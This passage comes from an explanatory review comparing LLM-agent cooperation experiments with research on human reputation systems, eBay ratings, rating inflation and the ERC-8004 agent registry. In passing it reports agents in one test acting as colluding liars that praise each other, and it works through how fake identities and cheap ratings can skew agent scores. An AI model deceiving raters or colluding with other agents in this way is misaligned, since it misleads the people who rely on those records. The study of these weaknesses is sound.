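Altruists and partner choice may have helped RepuNet, but they can't be necessary for cooperation, because ALIGN had neither. RepuNet may be better compared with CoopEval's repetition mechanism than with its reputation mechanism, since Ren and colleagues found that gossip added little to what agents learned from their own dealings. Repetition reached 77 percent in CoopEval's Prisoner's Dilemma.

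The lack of a shared norm is a more promising explanation. CoopEval's agents saw what others had done, but they had no shared rule for which defections to excuse. Tewolde suggests in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that this may be one reason they struggled. ALIGN's test of one-digit reports supports the idea, since donors gave much more often on average once everyone knew what the digits meant. Nobody has tested whether adding a shared norm would improve CoopEval's results.

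The incentives also differed greatly. If defection is punished permanently, a good record in ALIGN's standard game was worth about 200 times as much in future benefits as a donor saved by refusing. In CoopEval's Prisoner's Dilemma, it was worth only 4 times the gain from defecting, or about 2 times if the punishment ends when the defection drops out of the three-round record. Zhu and colleagues' runs with a discount factor of 0.5 partly test the effect of this difference, because they lower the ratio to about 3. Donors in those runs still gave about two-thirds of the time, so weaker incentives probably explain some but not all of the gap.

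The mix of models may matter as much, though this is conjecture. Agents running on the same model are likely to read a record the same way, which gives them something like a shared norm without having to agree on one. In a mixed group, agents may disagree about which defections were justified, and Tewolde and colleagues suggest that a few uncooperative agents could undermine the system for everyone. The results for repetition support this indirectly, since it scored 0.587 in the mixed population and nearly 1 after selection had changed the mix.

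The wording of the prompts is another possible explanation, also untested. ALIGN's prompts called the moves "cooperate" and "defect" and asked recipients to consider whether a donor was trustworthy. These familiar words could evoke human norms about helping and cheating. CoopEval's agents had to work out that A0 was the cooperative move.

ALIGN and CoopEval also had no models in common. CoopEval's newer models nearly always defected without a mechanism, but that can't fully explain why the results differed, because most of ALIGN's models also gave nothing without gossip.

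Running CoopEval's reputation game with a single model in each group would test the effect of mixing models. To test the effect of a norm, researchers could let the agents propose and vote on rules for judging defections, as the agents already do for mediators and contracts. Tewolde cautions that CoopEval compares particular implementations rather than whole families of mechanisms, and that other implementations could produce a different ranking. The voting stage, which the reputation game lacked, may partly explain why mediators and contracts did so well.

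### What mediators and contracts require

Mediators and contracts also relied on support that a real group of agents might not have. Agents that may have competing owners must trust a mediator and let it control their moves once they delegate. A contract requires someone to verify what each agent did and enforce payment, and agents must have something of value to transfer. CoopEval's software handled all of this without cost or error. A reputation system requires reliable records and lasting identities, but nobody has to give up control of an agent or hold its money.

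Agents can also sign bad contracts. In the public-goods game with contracts, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than it would have earned if nobody had contributed, while Qwen averaged 1.78. These averages varied widely between repetitions, but Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

On the lake, a mediator could catch 10 tons for each of the five agents if they all delegated. If one refused, a mediator built like CoopEval's could punish it only by over-fishing for the other four, which would hurt them too. The same weakness may explain why mediators did worst in the public-goods game, where one agent acting alone can stop the plan from working.

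A contract suits the lake better because the penalty can grow with the offence. Suppose an agent must give the others one ton for every ton it takes beyond 10. An agent that takes 20 tons gains 10, gives up 10, and still bears its share of the smaller catch the next month. The same is true of an agent that takes 35 tons, whereas a fixed loss of standing might not deter it from taking that much. But somebody has to measure the catches and collect the fish, and anyone who can do that could probably enforce a quota directly.

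## Ratings and identities in systems already in use

In CoopEval, RepuNet and ALIGN, the software fixed every agent's name, so no agent could escape its record by returning under a new one. Real rating systems often lack this safeguard, and their raters may have reasons not to tell the truth. Most of the evidence on these systems comes from online markets, where people trade in pairs and share no resource that can run out. One side usually pays first and hopes the other will keep its promise, as in the investment game.

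### Why newcomers have to pay

On many websites, a person with a bad record can register again under a new name. Friedman and Resnick (1999), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, worked out how this affects cooperation. In their model, the members of a large group pair off at random each round to play a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player gets 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other player loses 1. Players can see the history of every name but can't tell a renamed player from a real newcomer. After each round, some players leave for good and the same number of newcomers arrive.

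If names were permanent, players could cooperate with everyone except those who had cheated in the previous round. But when new names are free, a player can cheat, gain 1 point and register again under a new name that everyone trusts.

Friedman and Resnick's solution is to make newcomers "pay their dues". When a newcomer meets an established player, the newcomer cooperates and the established player defects. Suppose a tenth of the players leave after each round. An established player that cheats gains 1 point but has to return as a newcomer. In the next round, it has a 90% chance of meeting an established player and getting −1 instead of 1. It has a 10% chance of meeting another newcomer and getting 1 instead of the 2 it could have taken under its old name. The average loss is 1.9 points, or 1.71 after allowing for the chance that the player leaves before the next round, which is more than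 the 1 point gained by cheating.

A loss of 1.71 is more than enough to deter a gain of 1, so established players need to exploit newcomers in only about 59 percent of rounds. The average payoff is then about 0.95 points per round instead of 1, and honest newcomers bear the loss. Friedman and Resnick proved that no equilibrium does significantly better in a large group whose members occasionally make mistakes. Any deterrent has to make an old name worth more than a new one, and taking points from newcomers does this with the smallest total loss. Mistreating newcomers only after a round in which somebody defected would help little, because in a large group somebody defects by mistake in almost every round.

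The loss is larger when players come and go more quickly. If a fifth of them leave each round, the average payoff falls to about 0.89. If 40 percent leave, dues can't deter cheating at all, because a cheat expects to lose only 0.96 points even when every established player exploits every newcomer. This could be a problem for software agents that operators start for a single task and then shut down.

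### Identities for software

An operator can copy an agent at almost no cost and run the copies at the same time under different names. The copies can also praise one another, as the two colluding liars did in one of ALIGN's tests.

Friedman and Resnick discuss two ways to avoid mistreating newcomers. One is an entry fee for each new name, but a fee large enough to deter a rich player may keep poor ones out. The other is an identifier that each person can obtain only once in a given market. An intermediary checks who the person is and certifies a pseudonym, using a cryptographic technique that keeps even the intermediary from learning which pseudonym it certified. People who refuse such an identifier reveal that they may want to escape their record.

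For software agents, this identifier would have to belong to the owner, who could otherwise get around a limit of one per agent by copying the agent. All of an owner's agents could then share one reputation, so if one were dishonest, the others could lose business.

### What a good record is worth

*The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) measured how much more buyers would pay a seller with a good record. One of the researchers, John Swanson, was an established dealer in vintage postcards with a net score above 2,000 and a single negative rating. He prepared matched pairs of lots, and a random device determined which lot in each pair he sold under his usual name and which under one of seven new names.

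Buyers were willing to pay 8.1 percent more under the established name, or about $1.20 on a typical lot. The estimate is imprecise even with 198 pairs, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about −1 to 19 percent. Some of the difference may have come from repeat customers, who bid more often on lots under the established name.

The lower price that new sellers get is a mild form of dues. Suppose a seller keeps the full payment for one lot without sending it, then starts again under a new name. The seller would have to sell about 13 lots at the lower price before its losses matched that gain. The lower price could last that long, since the new names did not earn measurably more after collecting a few good ratings. But Resnick and colleagues could not determine whether the premium was large enough to deter cheating.

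Resnick and colleagues also tested bad ratings by buying lots from three of the new names and leaving one or two complaints about each. In 35 further pairs, these names did not do measurably worse than new names without complaints. The sample was small, but the researchers suspect that most buyers looked only at the net score beside each lot, which barely revealed the complaints. An LLM agent could easily read the whole record, although CoopEval's agents did not cooperate more when they had more history to read.

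### Why bad ratings are rare

On eBay, a seller could once answer a buyer's complaint with a complaint about the buyer. Friedman and Resnick report that users hesitated to leave negative ratings, apparently because they feared this retaliation. Friedman and Resnick also mention a buyer who received a cheque for more than the purchase price after a sale went wrong, along with a request not to leave a negative comment. Recipients in ALIGN had neither of these reasons to stay silent.

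eBay later prevented sellers from responding with negative ratings. According to Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020), in *Reputation Inflation*, Klein and colleagues found that ratings then became more informative and buyers more satisfied. Other platforms reveal both sides' ratings at the same time, so that neither can respond to the other's. When Airbnb introduced this, the share of five-star ratings fell by only 1.2 percent, which suggests that fear of a bad rating in return was not the main reason for high ratings there.

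Filippas and colleagues studied an online labour market that also revealed ratings simultaneously, yet the share of five-star ratings rose from 33 to 85 percent in six years. To find out whether employers had become more satisfied, the researchers trained a program to predict star ratings from the written comments in early reviews, then applied it to later ones. The comments had become more favourable, but much less so than the ratings, and the researchers attribute more than half of the rise in ratings to lower standards. Employers who called a worker's performance "terrible" gave 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015.

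For ten months, the platform also asked employers for a private rating that neither the worker nor other employers would see. Among those who said privately that they would definitely not hire the worker again, 28 percent publicly gave four stars or more. The platform then published averages of the private ratings, grouped so that workers usually couldn't tell who had given which. These ratings started to rise immediately, although the written comments changed little. Fear of retaliation is unlikely to explain the rise, since the ratings were nearly anonymous. Employers seem to have been reluctant to damage a worker's prospects.

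This reluctance can reinforce itself, because once most workers have five stars, a four-star rating harms a worker more than it used to, and fewer employers are willing to give one. Average ratings also rose in four other marketplaces that Filippas and colleagues examined.

LLM agents may also be reluctant to give bad ratings, as the mostly positive gossip in RepuNet suggests. Agents that share a lake could avoid this problem by reporting how many tons of fish each agent caught instead of grading its conduct.

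### A public registry for AI agents

Reputation records for AI agents are already in use. ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for registries of agents on Ethereum and compatible blockchains, which are public ledgers that no single company controls. It went live on Ethereum on January 29, 2026. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes its rules and measures its use on three blockchains until May 13.

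The standard defines three registries. The first gives each agent a number and a digital token, and whoever holds the token owns the identity. Owners can transfer tokens, so a buyer could acquire a good record without having earned it. Owners can also change the file that describes an agent's services, and these rules don't require them to keep using the same program under that identity.

The second registry holds feedback, which can come from any blockchain address except those of the agent's owner and authorised operators. Each record contains a number and two labels that the reviewer can choose freely. It can also link to a file with evidence of a payment or a completed task, but the registry neither requires nor checks this evidence. Anyone can post a reply to feedback, and reviewers can withdraw theirs, although it remains visible.

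The registry has no official score. Anyone who consults it has to choose which reviewers and labels to include in an average. According to the standard, an average of all reviewers is easy to manipulate, and other systems that rate the reviewers will probably emerge.

The third registry is for independent checks of an agent's work, but Xiong and colleagues found no working version of it on the three blockchains.

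### What the registries contained

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Registered agents** | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| **Agents with a valid file and a listed service** | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| **Feedback records** | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| **Records with no evidence of a payment or task** | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| **Median cost of posting one record** | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
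| **Reviewers flagged as coordinated** | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| **Rated agents left without feedback if flagged records are removed** | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Most registered agents were placeholders rather than working services. Registering many at once was easy, and one Ethereum transaction created 182 of them.

Xiong and colleagues checked whether the reviewers on Base had been customers, in which case the missing evidence might not matter. Only 6.2 percent of the reviewers had ever sent anyone a payment of the kind that agents there commonly use.

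The numbers were also hard to compare. Reviewers used some labels for scores out of 100 and others for yes-or-no answers or revenue in dollars. Even under the label "review", some reviewers gave scores out of 5 and others out of 100.

Because the registry accepts extremely large and small numbers, one record can move a simple average almost anywhere. The most-rated agent had 1,552 records and an average of 99.9. A single rating of about −155,000 would bring that average down to zero. Limiting ratings to the range from 0 to 100 would help less than one might expect, because most agents have so few. To raise an agent's average from *m* to a target *t* with ratings of 100, an attacker needs

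n(t − m) / (100 − t)

of them, where *n* is the number of existing ratings. An agent with two ratings that average 85 needs only one more to reach 90. The median agent on each blockchain also needed just one, which on Base would cost about a quarter of a cent.

The rule against rating one's own agent is easy to evade by opening a new address. To look for this, Xiong and colleagues traced where each reviewer's address had received its first money and flagged groups of addresses with a common source. A common source doesn't prove fraud, since one organisation might set up addresses for several independent users. But the largest groups also rated many agents one after another, reusing the same scores and labels, which looks more like automated rating than separate customers.

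Among agents that also had other feedback, the flagged ratings had raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9.1 on BNB Smart Chain. Xiong and colleagues showed that the records were unreliable, but they did not study whether anybody relied on these scores or lost money because of them.

Several of the weaknesses have fairly simple remedies. Xiong and colleagues recommend fixed scales, medians instead of averages, and proof of a payment or task for each rating. They also want to limit the influence of each person or organisation rather than each address, which is harder because the registry doesn't know who controls an address.

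*AgentValve* (2026) proposes limiting the influence of fake identities with a network of trust. Honest agents decide how much trust to extend to others, and creating more identities within a group doesn't increase the total trust the group receives from outside. A real newcomer would presumably also have to persuade another agent to trust it before it has any influence.

### Names on a lake

No published study appears to have measured how a rating system in use affects a shared resource. Easy registration of new names would probably do more damage on a shared fishing lake than in a market, because each name might bring a share of the catch. Suppose the rules divide the sustainable catch of 50 tons equally among registered agents. With five agents, each gets 10 tons. If one owner registers five more names, that owner holds six of the ten shares and gets 30 tons, while the other four agents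 get 5 tons each.

New names also weaken bans. An agent that over-fishes and loses its place could return the next month as a newcomer. A rule could make newcomers wait a month before fishing, but this would only just cancel the gain in the earlier example, because the offender would take 20 tons in the first month and none in the second, the same total as an honest agent that takes 10 in each. A two-month wait would deter over-fishing, but honest newcomers would also lose two months' catch. An owner could avoid even the longer wait by registering spare names in advance, unless the waiting period and the quota applied to owners rather than names.
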